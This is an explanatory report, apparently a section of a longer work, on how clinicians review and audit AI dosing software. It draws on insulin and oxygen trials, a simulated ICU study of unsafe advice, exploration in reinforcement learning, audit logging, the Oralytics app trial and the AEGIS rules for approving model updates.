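Doctors accepted 26 of the 27 CURATE.AI doses they considered, but this doesn't show whether they would have caught a bad one. On the insulin ward, a nurse or doctor would confirm the software's proposed dose every hour, as the last check before the patient receives the insulin. This kind of review catches some errors much more reliably than others. All numbers for the insulin patient are illustrative.

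### Errors that a reviewer can and can't catch

A proposal of 10 units per hour for a patient at 190 mg/dL stands out because nobody on the ward would give that dose. A reviewer can also catch some doses that are usually normal but wrong for a particular patient. For example, if a patient has stopped eating and the software has no record of it, the nurse can see the untouched tray and refuse a proposed 4 units.

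The reviewing clinician has little chance of noticing that a proposal of 4 units is exploratory, because it looks the same on the screen as any other proposal of 4 units. Suppose the greedy dose is 3 units for 70% of the ward's patients at this glucose level and 4 units for the other 30%. The software proposes the greedy dose 80% of the time and each neighbouring dose 10% of the time. Then 31% of all proposals are for 4 units, and nearly a quarter of those are exploratory.

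Doctors also choose such different doses that one extra unit would not look odd. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), 38 intensive-care doctors treated the same simulated patients. Before seeing any advice, they chose widely varying doses of fluid and vasopressor from the same information.

Small errors that affect every patient are even harder to catch. If a faulty update makes the software propose 4 units to every patient who should get 3, each proposal will look reasonable to the clinician approving it. Only someone who compares hundreds of proposals will see that they have all gone up.

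### Unsafe advice in a simulated intensive-care unit

Festor, who also led the study that added a penalty to the AI Clinician, designed this experiment to measure how often doctors stop dangerous advice. Each doctor saw six simulated patients with sepsis, in a room with a mannequin, a vital-signs monitor, a paper chart and a screen for the software's advice. A researcher played the nurse. The doctor chose fluid and vasopressor doses for the coming hour, saw the recommended doses, and then chose again. The doctor also said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out.

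The researchers had written all six recommendations themselves. Four were safe, and the other two involved extreme under- or overdosing, such as a large increase in vasopressor for a patient with leaky heart valves and raised blood pressure. The researchers told the doctors that the system had performed well on historical data but that nobody had evaluated it prospectively.

| | Safe advice | Unsafe advice |
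|---|---|---|
| Recommendations shown | 152 | 76 |
| Doctor would stop it | 29% | 83% |
| Doctor wanted a second opinion after seeing it | 36% | 57% |
| Average number of times the doctor's gaze rested on the advice screen | 700 | 960 |

The abstract reports that 92% of clinicians rejected unsafe advice, but that figure includes doctors who asked for senior help without stopping the recommendation, on the assumption that the senior doctor would have refused the dose. Doctors did not themselves stop about 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations, and in about six of those cases they did not ask anyone for help either.

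Junior doctors asked for a second opinion 70% of the time, compared with 28% for senior doctors. Junior doctors stopped slightly fewer unsafe recommendations themselves, though the difference could be due to chance. Festor and colleagues suggest that junior doctors may need access to senior advice when they use some of these tools. A ward that relies on this advice has to make it available overnight too.

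The screen also showed four kinds of explanation: how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives, how it would change predicted short-term mortality, which patient data had influenced it most, and which past cases had mattered most in training. Eye-tracking worked for 19 of the doctors. They looked at the screen as a whole 37% more when the advice was unsafe, but didn't look significantly more at the explanations. They also didn't go back to the chart or monitor to work out what was wrong. They probably recognised the extreme doses from the numbers alone.

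The experiment had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether the explanations changed any decisions, but it gives hospitals little reason to rely on them as a safeguard. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a system at Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai where the doctor must click a button to see the ten most important reasons for an insulin dose. A doctor who finds nothing odd about a dose of 4 units is unlikely to click it.

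Exploration also makes a proposed dose harder to explain. If the software proposed 4 units because of a random draw, a list of the patient data that influenced the choice would be misleading. A comparison of estimated values would be accurate, but it would show that the software rates 3 units slightly higher than the 4 units it recommends.

### Advice can change a dose even when a doctor rejects it

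Festor and colleagues also measured how far each doctor moved towards the recommended dose:

influence = (final dose − initial dose) / (recommended dose − initial dose)

Suppose a doctor plans to give 3 units of insulin per hour, the software recommends 8, and the doctor settles on 4. The doctor has moved one fifth of the way toward the recommendation, so its influence is 0.2. The doctor has rejected a dangerous dose but is still giving a third more insulin than planned.

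In the experiment, unsafe and safe advice did not differ significantly in their influence on doctors. Doctors changed at least one dose in 46% of cases. Their vasopressor doses shifted by an average of 0.08 µg/kg/min after unsafe advice and 0.01 after safe advice, probably because the unsafe doses were much further from what they had planned. Clinicians usually consider anything above 0.5 high, so a shift of 0.08 is not trivial. In one of the scenarios where unsafe advice clearly changed the doses, doctors who hadn't asked for help showed no apparent shift, so a second opinion might have corrected some of it.

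Colleagues had a smaller effect. For one of the two unsafe recommendations, the nurse made three scripted attempts to change each doctor's mind. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, went from stopping the unsafe advice to accepting it.

Several features of the experiment probably made the doctors more alert than they would be on a ward. They had no time pressure, they committed to a dose before seeing the advice, and a third of the advice was unsafe. The unsafe doses were also extreme, which the researchers acknowledge may have inflated the share that doctors stopped.

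Suppose instead that one proposal in 1,000 is dangerous, and that reviewers refuse safe and unsafe proposals as often as they did in the experiment. They would refuse about 290 of every 1,000 proposals, and on average fewer than one of these would be dangerous. A ward could not sustain that many refusals for long, so reviewers would start accepting more proposals and would probably miss more of the dangerous ones.

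### Signs of growing reliance

Acceptance rose with use when Wang and colleagues introduced their insulin system, RL-DITR, at Zhongshan Hospital. In May 2022, three endocrinologists reviewed 40 of its treatment plans, and they repeated the review after more than two weeks of daily work with the system. In the second review, they adopted 77.5% of the plans, which the researchers describe as an increase of 31.25%. If they mean a relative increase, the first figure was about 59%.

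They interpret the change as growing trust. That may be right, because the doctors had had time to learn what the system did well. But the adoption rate would change in the same way if the doctors had begun to check less carefully, so it can't distinguish between the two explanations.

Comparing adoption with independent agreement is more informative. RL-DITR roughly matched an expert panel's own doses in 81% of cases, but in the later trial, physicians who saw its recommendations before choosing a dose adopted 90.2% of them. The patients and doctors were different, and a doctor can reasonably accept a dose that is 25% away from their own. Still, the physicians probably would not have chosen some of the adopted doses unprompted.

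Festor and colleagues cite similar results from other studies. In an earlier experiment with written sepsis cases, advice from software significantly changed the doses doctors chose. In medical imaging, explanations did not help physicians identify biased models.

A ward could measure reliance by asking reviewers to enter their own dose before seeing the software's, perhaps for one proposal in 20. It could then calculate how much the advice influences reviewers and check whether that influence rises from month to month. To test whether reviewers catch errors, the ward could include deliberately wrong proposals in simulated cases during staff training, with some of the wrong doses inside the dose range.

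### Two insulin trials in which doctors approved the doses

In the RL-DITR trial, the treating physician confirmed the software's doses twice a day for up to five days. Mean daily glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L. The share of time glucose was between 3.9 and 10.0 mmol/L rose from 61.4% to 85.5%, while the share below 3.9 stayed at just over 1%. All patients received standard meals, which may also have helped.

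The trial of the second system, iNCDSS, was a much stronger test. Ying and colleagues randomly assigned patients at three hospitals in Shanghai to five days of insulin doses from either the software or senior physicians. Time in the target glucose range was 76.4% with the software and 73.6% with the physicians. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 2.7 percentage points worse for the software to 8.0 better. The researchers had set the limit for non-inferiority in advance at 6 points worse.

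| | RL-DITR | iNCDSS |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 16 patients, no comparison group | 149 patients, randomised |
| Used reinforcement learning? | Yes | Not stated |
| Locked during the trial? | Probably, as the trial procedures mention no retraining | Not stated |
| Dose limits | Insulin doses of 1 to 40 units, with training that pulled them towards clinicians' doses | Not stated in the main article |
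| Who approved the doses | Treating physician, twice a day | Physicians, on morning rounds |
| Recommendations not adopted | 9.8% | 8 of 760 (1.1%) |

The iNCDSS result should not count as evidence for reinforcement learning, because Ying and colleagues describe the system only in terms of artificial intelligence and machine learning. Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues (2026) also call it machine learning-driven in *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*.

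iNCDSS is probably not a later version of RL-DITR, although the two systems have several developers in common. Their trials overlapped in 2022, and Ying and colleagues cite a different paper as the source of their system. The same hospital also installed the model with the explanation button in December 2022, so it had more than one insulin program.

Neither trial tested whether doctors can safely review exploratory doses. RL-DITR planned seven doses ahead and recommended the plan with the highest predicted value. Ying and colleagues describe no deliberate exploration either. Their trial also excluded patients with severe heart, liver or kidney disease, and did not cover patients receiving steroids or nutrition support. A doctor's extra knowledge might matter most for these patients.

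Physicians rejected only eight iNCDSS recommendations. Without knowing their reasons, or how those patients would have done on the recommended doses, it is impossible to say whether the rejections were right or whether a more careful reviewer would have rejected many more. The glucose results suggest that the accepted doses were generally good, but they don't show that physicians would have caught a bad one.

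Rodrigues and colleagues reviewed seven randomised trials of such insulin systems, including this one, and found no increase in severe low glucose or other serious adverse events. They caution that the trials were small and short and tested very different kinds of software.

### Should the screen mark exploratory doses?

The screen could mark a proposal of 4 units as exploratory and show the greedy dose of 3 beside it. The main argument for this is that a reviewer can't responsibly approve a dose without knowing why the software proposed it. A nurse who sees an unmarked 4 may assume that something in the patient's condition calls for more insulin. If she knows the extra unit is there to gather information, she can consider whether this patient is suitable for that. She might accept 4 units for a stable patient and refuse it for someone whose kidneys are failing, even though the dose is within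 the allowed range for both.

Marking also makes it easier to be honest with patients, because a doctor can't truthfully tell a family why a patient received 4 units if the screen didn't show the reason.

The argument against review is that many reviewers would choose 3 units instead of the proposed 4. If they replaced half of the exploratory doses, the software would have to propose 4 units about 440 times for patients to receive it 220 times, the number needed in the earlier example. These overrides would also complicate the later comparison between 3 and 4 units. Even when reviewers accept the dose, they may watch the patient more closely and correct low glucose sooner, which would make 4 units look safer than it is in ordinary use.

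The label may also suggest that 4 units is worse when the software has little evidence that either dose is better. With 20 patients on hourly insulin and 20% of proposals exploratory, staff would see 96 labels a day. Nurses already override more than nine in ten soft-limit warnings on infusion pumps, so they might soon stop reading these labels too.

Asking for approval before the random draw may work better. The screen would list 2, 3 and 4 units, with 3 marked as the greedy dose, and the nurse would remove any dose she would not give this patient. The software would then draw from the remaining doses and record their new probabilities. Because the nurse decides before the draw, her refusals can't depend on which dose came up.

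The screen could then show the result, marked as exploratory if it is not the greedy dose, and the clinician could still stop the dose if the patient's condition had changed. To save time, one approval could last until the dose range expires, as long as the patient's condition does not change. Closer monitoring would still be a problem, but the ward could reduce it by checking glucose on the same schedule after every dose.

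### Offering several doses instead of one

A *set-valued policy* goes further and leaves the final choice to the clinician. It proposes every dose whose estimated long-term value is close enough to the best:

offered doses = all a for which Q(s, a) ≥ max Q(s, b) − ζ

The maximum is over all doses b in the dose range, and ζ is the largest loss in value that the designers will accept. For the insulin patient, the estimated values are 1.00 for 3 units, 0.98 for 4 and 0.90 for 2. With ζ at 0.05, the policy offers 3 and 4 units. At 0.1 it offers all three doses, and at zero only 3 units.

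A list of doses suits cases where there is no good reason for the policy to recommend only one. The clinician can use information the software doesn't have, choosing 3 for a patient who is eating poorly and 4 for one who has just started steroids. If the list contains only one dose, the clinician learns that the software rates the alternatives clearly lower.

Small losses can add up, however. The estimated value of 4 units assumes that the policy will make the best choice at every later hour. If clinicians give up 0.05 every hour, the total loss over 24 hours could reach 1.2, ignoring the discount factor. A stricter version assumes that the clinician will always pick the worst dose on the list:

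Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ · min Q(s′, a′) ], with the minimum over the doses offered in s′

The program must calculate the values and the lists together, because each depends on the other. A dose then stays on the list only if its value is acceptable even when later choices are poor. The lists still depend on accurate estimates. If the value of 2 units is wrongly estimated at 0.99, the policy will offer 2 units as though it were nearly as good as 3.

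With a set-valued policy, the nurse may be able to predict that the screen will offer 3 and 4 units, but not which one the doctor will choose. The doctors' choices create some variation to learn from without any random draws. But doctors will tend to choose 4 units for patients who they think need more insulin, so comparing the outcomes has the same weakness as a comparison based on ordinary hospital records. The screen could include an "either dose" button for doctors with no preference. The software would then choose at random and record the probability, which would give a fair comparison for those patients.

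Choosing among several doses might make reviewers think harder than pressing a single "confirm" button. It might equally lead them to click whichever dose comes first, so the screen should list doses by size, not by estimated value. The human trials of RL-DITR and iNCDSS don't show which would happen, because each system recommended only one regimen. RL-DITR kept the ten highest-valued plans at each step of its search, so a version could feasibly show the doctor several of them.

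### Supervising an automatic system

Approving every dose also takes time. For 20 patients on hourly insulin, staff would have to make 480 decisions a day, or eight hours of work at a minute each. With RL-DITR and iNCDSS, the workload was smaller because doctors approved doses only once or twice a day. The propofol program of Moore and colleagues chose a rate every five seconds, too often for anyone to have approved each one.

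In *supervised automation*, clinicians set a target and limits, the machine adjusts the dose, and staff monitor the patient and can take over. SAVE-O2 AI, a randomised trial published in August 2026, tested this approach with oxygen in 300 adults at four US hospitals. Critical Care Reviews describes the device, the O2matic PRO100, as a trend-based closed-loop system. It measured the patient's blood oxygen saturation with a sensor and adjusted the oxygen flow between 0 and 15 litres per minute to keep saturation at 92% to 94%.

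This device is a feedback controller, and the published descriptions mention no reinforcement learning or exploration. The "AI" in the trial's name appears to stand for "Autonomous" and "Intervention", since the registry entry, reproduced in FindATrial's *Using an automated system to manage oxygen levels in critically ill patients*, gives the full title as "Strategy to Avoid Excessive Oxygen Using an Autonomous Oxygen Titration Intervention". However, CU Anschutz (2026), the university that led the trial, calls the device an AI system in its announcement.

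| | Automatic oxygen | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 152 | 148 |
| Time at 90% to 96% saturation | 85% | 63% |
| Time above 96% | 9.2% | 29.1% |
| Time below 88% | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| Respiratory failure within 28 days | 14 | 11 |
| Deaths in hospital within 28 days | 4 | 5 |

The device controlled oxygen much better than staff did, mostly by preventing excess oxygen. This is unsurprising, since staff typically checked patients every one to two hours in intensive care and every four to eight hours on ordinary wards. The trial found no clear benefit for respiratory failure, length of stay or survival, but it was too small to detect most differences in these outcomes. An earlier meta-analysis, *Closed-loop oxygen control for critically ill patients*, also found more time in the target range but no link with lower mortality. It suggests such devices may reduce staff workload.

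The automatic system depended heavily on its sensor. Automatic control increased time in the target range by 28 percentage points when measured by the device's sensor, but by only 14 when measured by an independent sensor that patients wore on the hospital's monitoring system. In one sleeping patient, a poor signal led the device to raise the flow to 15 litres per minute, which the limits allowed without anyone's approval. The patient later had a nosebleed, and the researchers then changed the protocol to require humidified oxygen above 8 litres per minute.

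Critical Care Reviews notes that the researchers did not report how often clinicians overrode the device. Without that number, it is hard to tell how much of the safety came from the controller and how much from the supervising staff.

Oxygen is also easier to automate than insulin. A sensor measures saturation continuously, and a change in flow usually takes effect within minutes, so the controller can correct errors quickly. If a ward measures glucose once an hour, staff may not discover for some time that a dose of 4 units was too much. This is why automatic insulin delivery normally relies on continuous glucose sensors.

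Rodrigues and colleagues describe a trial in which six adults with type 1 diabetes each used one such system for a week. The system replaced an established control algorithm with a compact neural network. In a retrospective comparison, 99% of the network's small insulin doses were within about 0.03 units of the original algorithm's, and the two never differed when glucose was below 70 mg/dL. Engineers who know the original algorithm can therefore closely predict the network's doses, which they could not do for a policy that explores.

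Automating exploration on the insulin ward would be a poor choice, because nobody would see an exploratory dose before the patient received it. The ward could let the software make small changes to the greedy dose without approval, but require approval for any exploratory dose. This would take much less time than approving every dose, and reviewers might pay more attention to 96 requests a day than to 480.

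Automation can also hide a patient's decline. *Oxygen Saturation Targeting in the Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* raises the concern that a newborn's saturation may look normal because the device keeps giving more oxygen, while urgent treatment is delayed. Insulin could hide an infection in the same way. If the software raises the rate from 3 units to 4 and then to 6, glucose may stay at 170 mg/dL while the patient becomes seriously ill. The ward should therefore set an alarm for a rising insulin dose as well as for high glucose.

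## Keeping an audit record and controlling updates

An alarm for a rising insulin dose works only if the software stores past doses, and most other checks on a dosing policy need a more detailed record. A reviewer may have to explain one dose to a family, compare doses of 3 and 4 units over thousands of hours, or decide whether a new version should replace the old one. The reviewer can do these things only if the software saved the right information at the time. All numbers for the insulin patient are illustrative.

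### What to store for each decision

The table shows the record for an hour in which the insulin policy explored. The policy uses epsilon-greedy exploration with ε = 0.1, and when it explores, it chooses randomly only among the permitted doses of 2, 3 and 4 units per hour.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Inputs as the software received them, with times | Glucose 190 mg/dL at 09:52, rising slowly; current rate 3 units |
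| Policy version | 2.3 |
| Dose range, and who confirmed it | 2 to 4 units, ward doctor at 08:00 |
| Greedy dose | 3 units |
| Dose before and after the separate check | 4 units, 4 units |
| Selection probability | 0.033 |
| Random seed and the number drawn | 48213; 0.981 |
| Dose given, from the pump's own log | 4 units from 10:04 |
| Reason for any override | None |

The recorded inputs must be the ones the software had at the time, even if they were wrong. If someone corrects the 09:52 reading to 160 mg/dL at noon and the hospital's database overwrites the old value, a later reviewer would see a proposal of 4 units at 160 and blame the policy for an error the meter caused. If an input was missing, the record should also show the value the software used instead.

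The audit record should take the dose given from the pump, because a nurse can confirm 4 units and then start the new rate 20 minutes late, or stop the infusion while the patient has a scan.

Data that isn't saved during a trial may be impossible to recover later. In *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials*, Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024) warn that changing the code mid-trial can make it hard to reconstruct selection probabilities afterwards. In their own toothbrushing trial, they also saved the raw sensor data behind each reward, because the main analysis used brushing quality rather than the reward. A ward that uses a learned policy to dose insulin should likewise save the glucose readings, so that clinicians can recalculate the reward if they later decide it was too lenient on low glucose.

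### Replaying one decision

Suppose the patient's family asks why he received 4 units at ten in the morning. The reviewer loads version 2.3 on a separate computer, enters the stored inputs and finds that the policy rates 3 units highest. With the stored range, the probabilities are 0.033 for 2 units, 0.933 for 3 and 0.033 for 4. The software draws a random number between 0 and 1 and proposes 2 units if the number is below 0.033, 4 if it is above 0.967 and 3 otherwise. The stored seed reproduces the draw of 0.981, so the software proposes 4 units, as it did that morning.

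If the replay gives 3 units instead, the reviewer looks for the earliest step that differs from the record. If the value estimates differ, the replay probably used the wrong inputs, or software that was changed without a new version number. If the estimates match but the probabilities don't, the range or ε has probably changed. If only the draw differs, the fault is in the seed. Many programs use one seed for a long series of draws, so the record needs either the position in the series or, more simply, the number drawn.

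Nobody on the ward should be able to see the seed beforehand. A doctor who knew that the next draw would produce 4 units could remove that dose for a patient she was worried about, and the patients who received 4 would no longer be a random selection.

A successful replay proves that the software worked as designed that morning, but not that the glucose reading was correct or that 4 units was a good dose to try. The reviewer needs the outcomes of many decisions to judge the dose.

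### Weighting outcomes by selection probability

Inverse-probability weighting estimates how patients would have done if all of them had been given a particular dose. For dose a, the estimate is:

average reward for a = (1/n) · Σ rᵢ / pᵢ, summed over the decisions in which patients received a

Here n is the total number of decisions, rᵢ is the reward that followed decision i, and pᵢ is the software's probability of choosing dose a in that decision. Each outcome is weighted by 1/pᵢ, the number of similar decisions it represents.

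The dose range affects how many outcomes there are to weight. The table gives the expected numbers for 3,000 proposals in states where 3 units is the greedy dose.

| | Proposals of 4 units | Weight of each | Proposals of 10 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration within the range | About 100 | 30 | None |
| Exploration over all eight levels | About 38 | 80 | About 38 |
| No exploration | None | – | None |

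If individual rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error of the average at 4 units is 0.05 with 100 outcomes and 0.08 with 38. The range makes 4 units easier to assess because the software no longer gives exploratory doses of 0, 1, 6, 8 and 10 units. Those doses now have a probability of zero, and weighting cannot compensate for the missing outcomes. The ward can therefore learn a good deal about doses near the greedy one, but nothing about whether its upper limit is too low.

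This gain depends on how the developer built the mask. If the software applies the mask to the original probabilities for all eight levels, it proposes 4 units only about 40 times, with a weight of 75, which is hardly better than having no range.

Weighting matters most when the policy treats different patients differently. Suppose half of the 3,000 decisions are for ordinary patients, whose greedy dose is 3 units, and half are for patients on steroids, whose greedy dose is 4 units.

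| | Proposals of 4 units | Average reward | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patients | 50 | 0.8 | 30 |
| Patients on steroids | 1,400 | 0.5 | 1.07 |

The plain average for 4 units is 0.51, because nearly all of these outcomes come from patients on steroids. The weighted estimate is 0.65, halfway between 0.8 and 0.5, which is correct for a ward with equal numbers of patients on and off steroids.

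The formula's estimate depends partly on how often the software happens to propose a dose. If it proposed 4 units 110 times instead of 100, with an average reward of 0.70, the formula would give 0.77. Analysts can avoid this by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by n, which gives 0.70 again but introduces a small bias when there are few outcomes.

The probabilities multiply over consecutive hours. Three exploratory proposals of 4 units in a row have a probability of 1 in 27,000, so a log of 3,000 decisions will probably not contain an example. The method can estimate the effect of one hour at 4 units followed by the policy's usual decisions. To estimate the effect of a whole day at 4 units, analysts need a model, as in fitted Q-evaluation, and have to accept its errors.

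### Why overrides break the calculation

Suppose the software proposes an exploratory dose of 4 units for 100 patients. If every patient received it, the 70 sturdier patients would average a reward of 0.8 and the 30 frail patients 0.4, for an overall average of 0.68. But the clinicians recognise the frail patients and give them 3 units instead.

The 70 patients who still receive 4 units have an average outcome of 0.80, which makes the dose look better than it is. Applying the original weight of 30 to their outcomes and dividing by 3,000 gives 0.56, which makes the dose look worse than it is. The analyst knows how likely the software was to propose 4 units, but a patient's probability of receiving that dose also depends on how likely the clinician was to accept the proposal. Nobody recorded the probability of acceptance, which was zero for the frail patients.

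A separate check that replaces forbidden doses doesn't cause this difficulty. It follows a fixed rule, so the analyst can work out the probability of every final dose.

Analysts can still compare patients by the dose the software proposed, whatever they received, because the software chose the proposal at random. This comparison is fair, but it measures the effect of proposing 4 units on a ward where clinicians may refuse. If they refuse often, it will understate the difference between the doses' effects. Alternatively, analysts can estimate each clinician's probability of accepting from the patient's condition and the recorded reasons, but this works only if the record includes everything that influenced the decision.

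The reasons therefore need to be specific. An analyst can't use "clinical judgement", but can learn from "not eating" or "kidney failure" how the patient differed from others. "Did not want an exploratory dose" suggests that the patient may not have differed. Asking the nurse to remove unsuitable doses before the draw avoids the problem, but the results then apply only to patients for whom she left 4 units on the list.

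### Oralytics, a learner that updated during a trial

The best-documented example of this kind of record-keeping is Oralytics, though it involves no drugs. Oralytics is a phone app that uses a reinforcement learning algorithm to decide when to prompt people to brush their teeth. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial that enrolled 79 patients of dental clinics in Los Angeles between September 2023 and July 2024. Each took part for 70 days. The algorithm decided twice a day whether to send each patient a prompt, and it updated its policy every Sunday morning using everyone's data so far.

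A mistake in this trial meant an annoying notification or a missed one, so the team could take risks that would be unacceptable with insulin. But the software had many of the problems a dosing policy would have.

The algorithm used a form of Thompson sampling that kept the probability of a prompt away from 0 and 1. It averaged the following function over its current uncertainty about the benefit of a prompt:

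ρ(x) = L_min + (L_max − L_min) / (1 + c · exp(−bx))ᵏ

Here x is the estimated benefit of sending a prompt over not sending one, L_min and L_max are the lowest and highest allowed probabilities, and b, c and k set the shape of the curve. These bounds limit probabilities, whereas clipping limits the dose. With bounds of 0.2 and 0.8, for instance, no outcome would need a weight above 5. The team also wanted a smooth curve so that a repeat of the trial would produce similar probabilities.

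The algorithm must sometimes choose an action it rates as inferior, as it must under the 10% minimum that Kanrar and colleagues recommend. Trella and colleagues say in a footnote that in a drug trial the patient's current state should restrict the available actions, as the ward's dose range does.

Because the algorithm pooled everyone's data, a participant's chance of a prompt depended partly on how other people had brushed. In simulations based on the trial, pooling gave an average brushing score of 69.7, compared with 69.4 when each person had a separate learner. The gain is small, and pooling makes the policy harder to explain because a reviewer needs the stored policy from the right week to work out any one probability.

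### Monitoring and fallback rules

The Oralytics team sorted possible faults into three levels before the trial. Red faults could harm participants or ruin the data, such as an unreasonable number of prompts or a failure to save values. Yellow faults stopped the algorithm from learning or personalising. Red and yellow faults triggered an immediate email to the engineers. Green faults needed only careful documentation so that analysts could allow for them later.

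The team also decided in advance what the software would do when something failed. Each morning it produced a full schedule for the next 70 days instead of a single decision, so that a phone that missed an update would still have something to follow. All the fallback rules came into use:

| Fault | Participants affected | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| The learning service went down, twice, for two days each time | 23 and 24 | Follow the last schedule the phone had received |
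| The software failed to read its own database, three times | 1, 1 and 5 | Send each prompt with probability 0.5 |
| Data on app use did not arrive, in two episodes of six and two days | 1 a day | Store the data point but leave it out of the update |

These fallbacks would need changing for insulin. Drawing 2, 3 or 4 units with equal probability would be a bad response to missing glucose data, and reusing yesterday's schedule could be dangerous. The ward's ordinary insulin protocol is a better fallback. Keeping doubtful data out of the next update is still worth copying, as is choosing fallbacks whose probabilities the analyst will know.

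One fault in Oralytics had the same effect as a clinician's override, because some participants did not receive the actions the algorithm had chosen. The program that passed schedules to the phones timed out too soon and sent these participants a blank schedule, although the algorithm had chosen its actions correctly and with known probabilities. Clinical staff noticed on their dashboard that only a small fraction of participants had prompts scheduled. The team recorded who was affected and at which decision times; without that record, analysts would have counted the undelivered prompts as delivered but ineffective.

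Another fault appeared only as the trial grew. With more participants, the software made more data requests per minute, until it exceeded a limit and got empty replies. An insulin policy that works for five patients could fail in the same way with 20.

An engineering fault saved the data of seven participants (9%) incorrectly, and the team had to exclude them from its analysis. According to the monitoring paper, the algorithm had caused no red faults by spring 2024, so this one may have started elsewhere in the system or been discovered later. In the published list of faults, five of the 15 entries are dated November and December 2024, months after the trial ended, and almost certainly belong to 2023. Automatic timestamps would prevent such date errors.

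The saved data let the team check whether the algorithm had learned anything. For each of 16 situations, the team reran it 500 times in a simulation where prompts had no effect in that situation, and compared the results with the real trial. In the evening, for people who had been brushing for only about 28 seconds, had received few prompts and had not opened the app the day before, the algorithm's confidence in prompts grew more than chance would explain. Its confidence also grew in a similar morning situation, but the reruns produced much the same pattern even though prompts had no effect in them. If a ward's insulin policy shifted from 3 units to 4 over several weeks, staff could run the same test before trusting the change.

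Trella and colleagues leave the trial's main health results to a separate analysis, so their paper provides evidence about how to run and audit a learning algorithm, but not about whether it improved participants' oral health.

### Locked policies and policies that keep learning

A policy that keeps learning can adapt when the ward starts using a new feeding formula, but the nurse may see different doses for the same state on different days. Lee (2026) distinguishes continuous learning, which changes a model almost in real time, from periodic updates released under controlled conditions. The frequency and scope of changes affect how well people can oversee them.

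Almost no medical AI on the market learns continuously. Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) report in *AEGIS* that such devices are generally locked after authorisation. One of the researchers, Farhad Abtahi, told the Greek news site Newsbeast that every improvement requires retraining and validation.

A locked policy can still explore. Version 2.3 of the insulin policy can propose 4 units once in 30 decisions for months without changing any of its estimates. Its developers can use the data to train version 2.4 elsewhere, and the ward can test that version before installing it. This suits both the nurse and the analyst, because the probabilities for a given state and range stay the same until the next release. The disadvantage is that improvements are delayed. If the data show in the second week that 4 units is better, patients keep getting mostly 3 until the new version is ready.

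### Testing a new version against the old

The ward can start by running both versions on the same dose map and on the last month's recorded inputs. Suppose the versions disagree in 43 of 1,000 states, by one dose level in 40 and by more in three. Clinicians should examine all three, and enough of the other 40 to see any pattern. They should also check that version 2.4 still reproduces the ward's known test cases, such as the patient with failing kidneys.

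The log can usually provide only a rough estimate of whether the new doses are better. If version 2.4 would choose 4 units instead of 3 in 300 of 3,000 past decisions (10%), the old policy will have tried 4 units in only about ten of those 300. With rewards as variable as before, the standard error is about 0.16, which is larger than most plausible improvements.

A period of silent running can then reveal technical faults. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* describes platform trials, which can provide evidence about outcomes. In these trials, researchers add each new version as another group and retire old versions when they are no longer relevant. On the insulin ward, the software could assign each new patient to version 2.3 or 2.4 at random and keep them on it for the whole stay, so the nurse would not have to change policies in the middle of a patient's treatment.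 The ward should keep version 2.3 installed and write a rule beforehand for when to return to it.

### AEGIS and decisions about updates

AEGIS, from researchers mainly at Sweden's Karolinska Institutet, is a set of rules for making these decisions consistently. *npj Digital Medicine* published it on 13 October 2026. The system tests each new version on a fixed group of patients whose data are never used for training, then makes one of four decisions. Separately, it raises an alarm if the version in use seems to be at risk.

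The researchers tried it on a model that detects sepsis. Sensitivity is the share of sepsis patients that the model identifies, and specificity is the share of other patients that it correctly leaves alone. Afdideh and colleagues set out the rules in a preprint:

| Decision | Rule for the sepsis model, in order of priority |
|---|---|
| Reject | Sensitivity below 0.65 |
| Clinical review | Sensitivity below 0.66, specificity below 0.60, or sensitivity more than 0.015 below the first approved version |
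| Conditional approval | Between 30% and 70% of monitored inputs have shifted, or there is a concern about fairness or explainability |
| Approve | None of the above |

Comparing each version with the first approved one guards against gradual decline. If each version's sensitivity only had to come within 0.01 of its predecessor's, ten updates could lower it by 0.10 without anyone rejecting one.

Over 11 rounds of retraining, the system issued all four decisions, but the researchers had designed the later rounds to trigger them. In the last round, for example, they corrupted the training data until sensitivity fell to 0.428. This tests whether the rules work as written, and in round 8 they apparently didn't. The system had sent round 7 to clinical review because sensitivity dropped from 0.723 to 0.702, but it approved round 8 with a sensitivity of 0.697. By the stated rule, round 8 should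 also have gone to review. The thresholds for shifted inputs also leave a gap. The alarm requires a shift in more than 90% of inputs, so a shift in 80% would trigger neither the alarm nor conditional approval.

Readers can find these faults only because the paper reports the measurements and thresholds for every round. AEGIS requires its own log to record the measured values, the thresholds, the reasons for the decision, and a hash of each dataset (a short code that changes if anyone alters the data). A dosing policy needs this record for every update, in addition to the record for every dose.

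In the test with the most practical value, Afdideh and colleagues used unaltered data from two hospitals to check whether AEGIS could detect that a batch of patients came from the second one. It raised no false alarms at the 30% threshold, but it needed batches of about 500 patients to detect the change reliably. A ward with five new insulin patients a day would need 100 days to reach that number.

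AEGIS also detects only changes in the inputs. It would detect a new glucose meter that reads high. But if the ward switched to a feeding formula that made patients need more insulin at the same glucose level, the inputs might look normal while the policy's doses became too small. Exploration could help reveal this change, because the log would show a growing advantage for 4 units over 3.

A second test, on software that outlines brain tumours in scans, shows how a fixed test group can make it hard to decide whether to accept an update. As the team added scans from patients who had not yet had surgery, the software's score on new scans rose from 0.892 to 0.931, where 1 is perfect overlap with an expert's outline. On the fixed group, all of whom had already been treated, the score fell from 0.742 to about 0.70. AEGIS rejected the last five versions. This is the right result for a hospital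 that still treats both kinds of patient, but if the hospital's patients had permanently changed, the rule would keep an outdated version in use.

Nobody has tested AEGIS on a dosing policy. A dosing policy would be harder to judge than the sepsis model, whose answers are either right or wrong, because the records don't contain a correct insulin dose for each patient. A fixed test group could show how often the dose changes or reaches a limit, but not whether patients would do better.

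### Regulation in the United States

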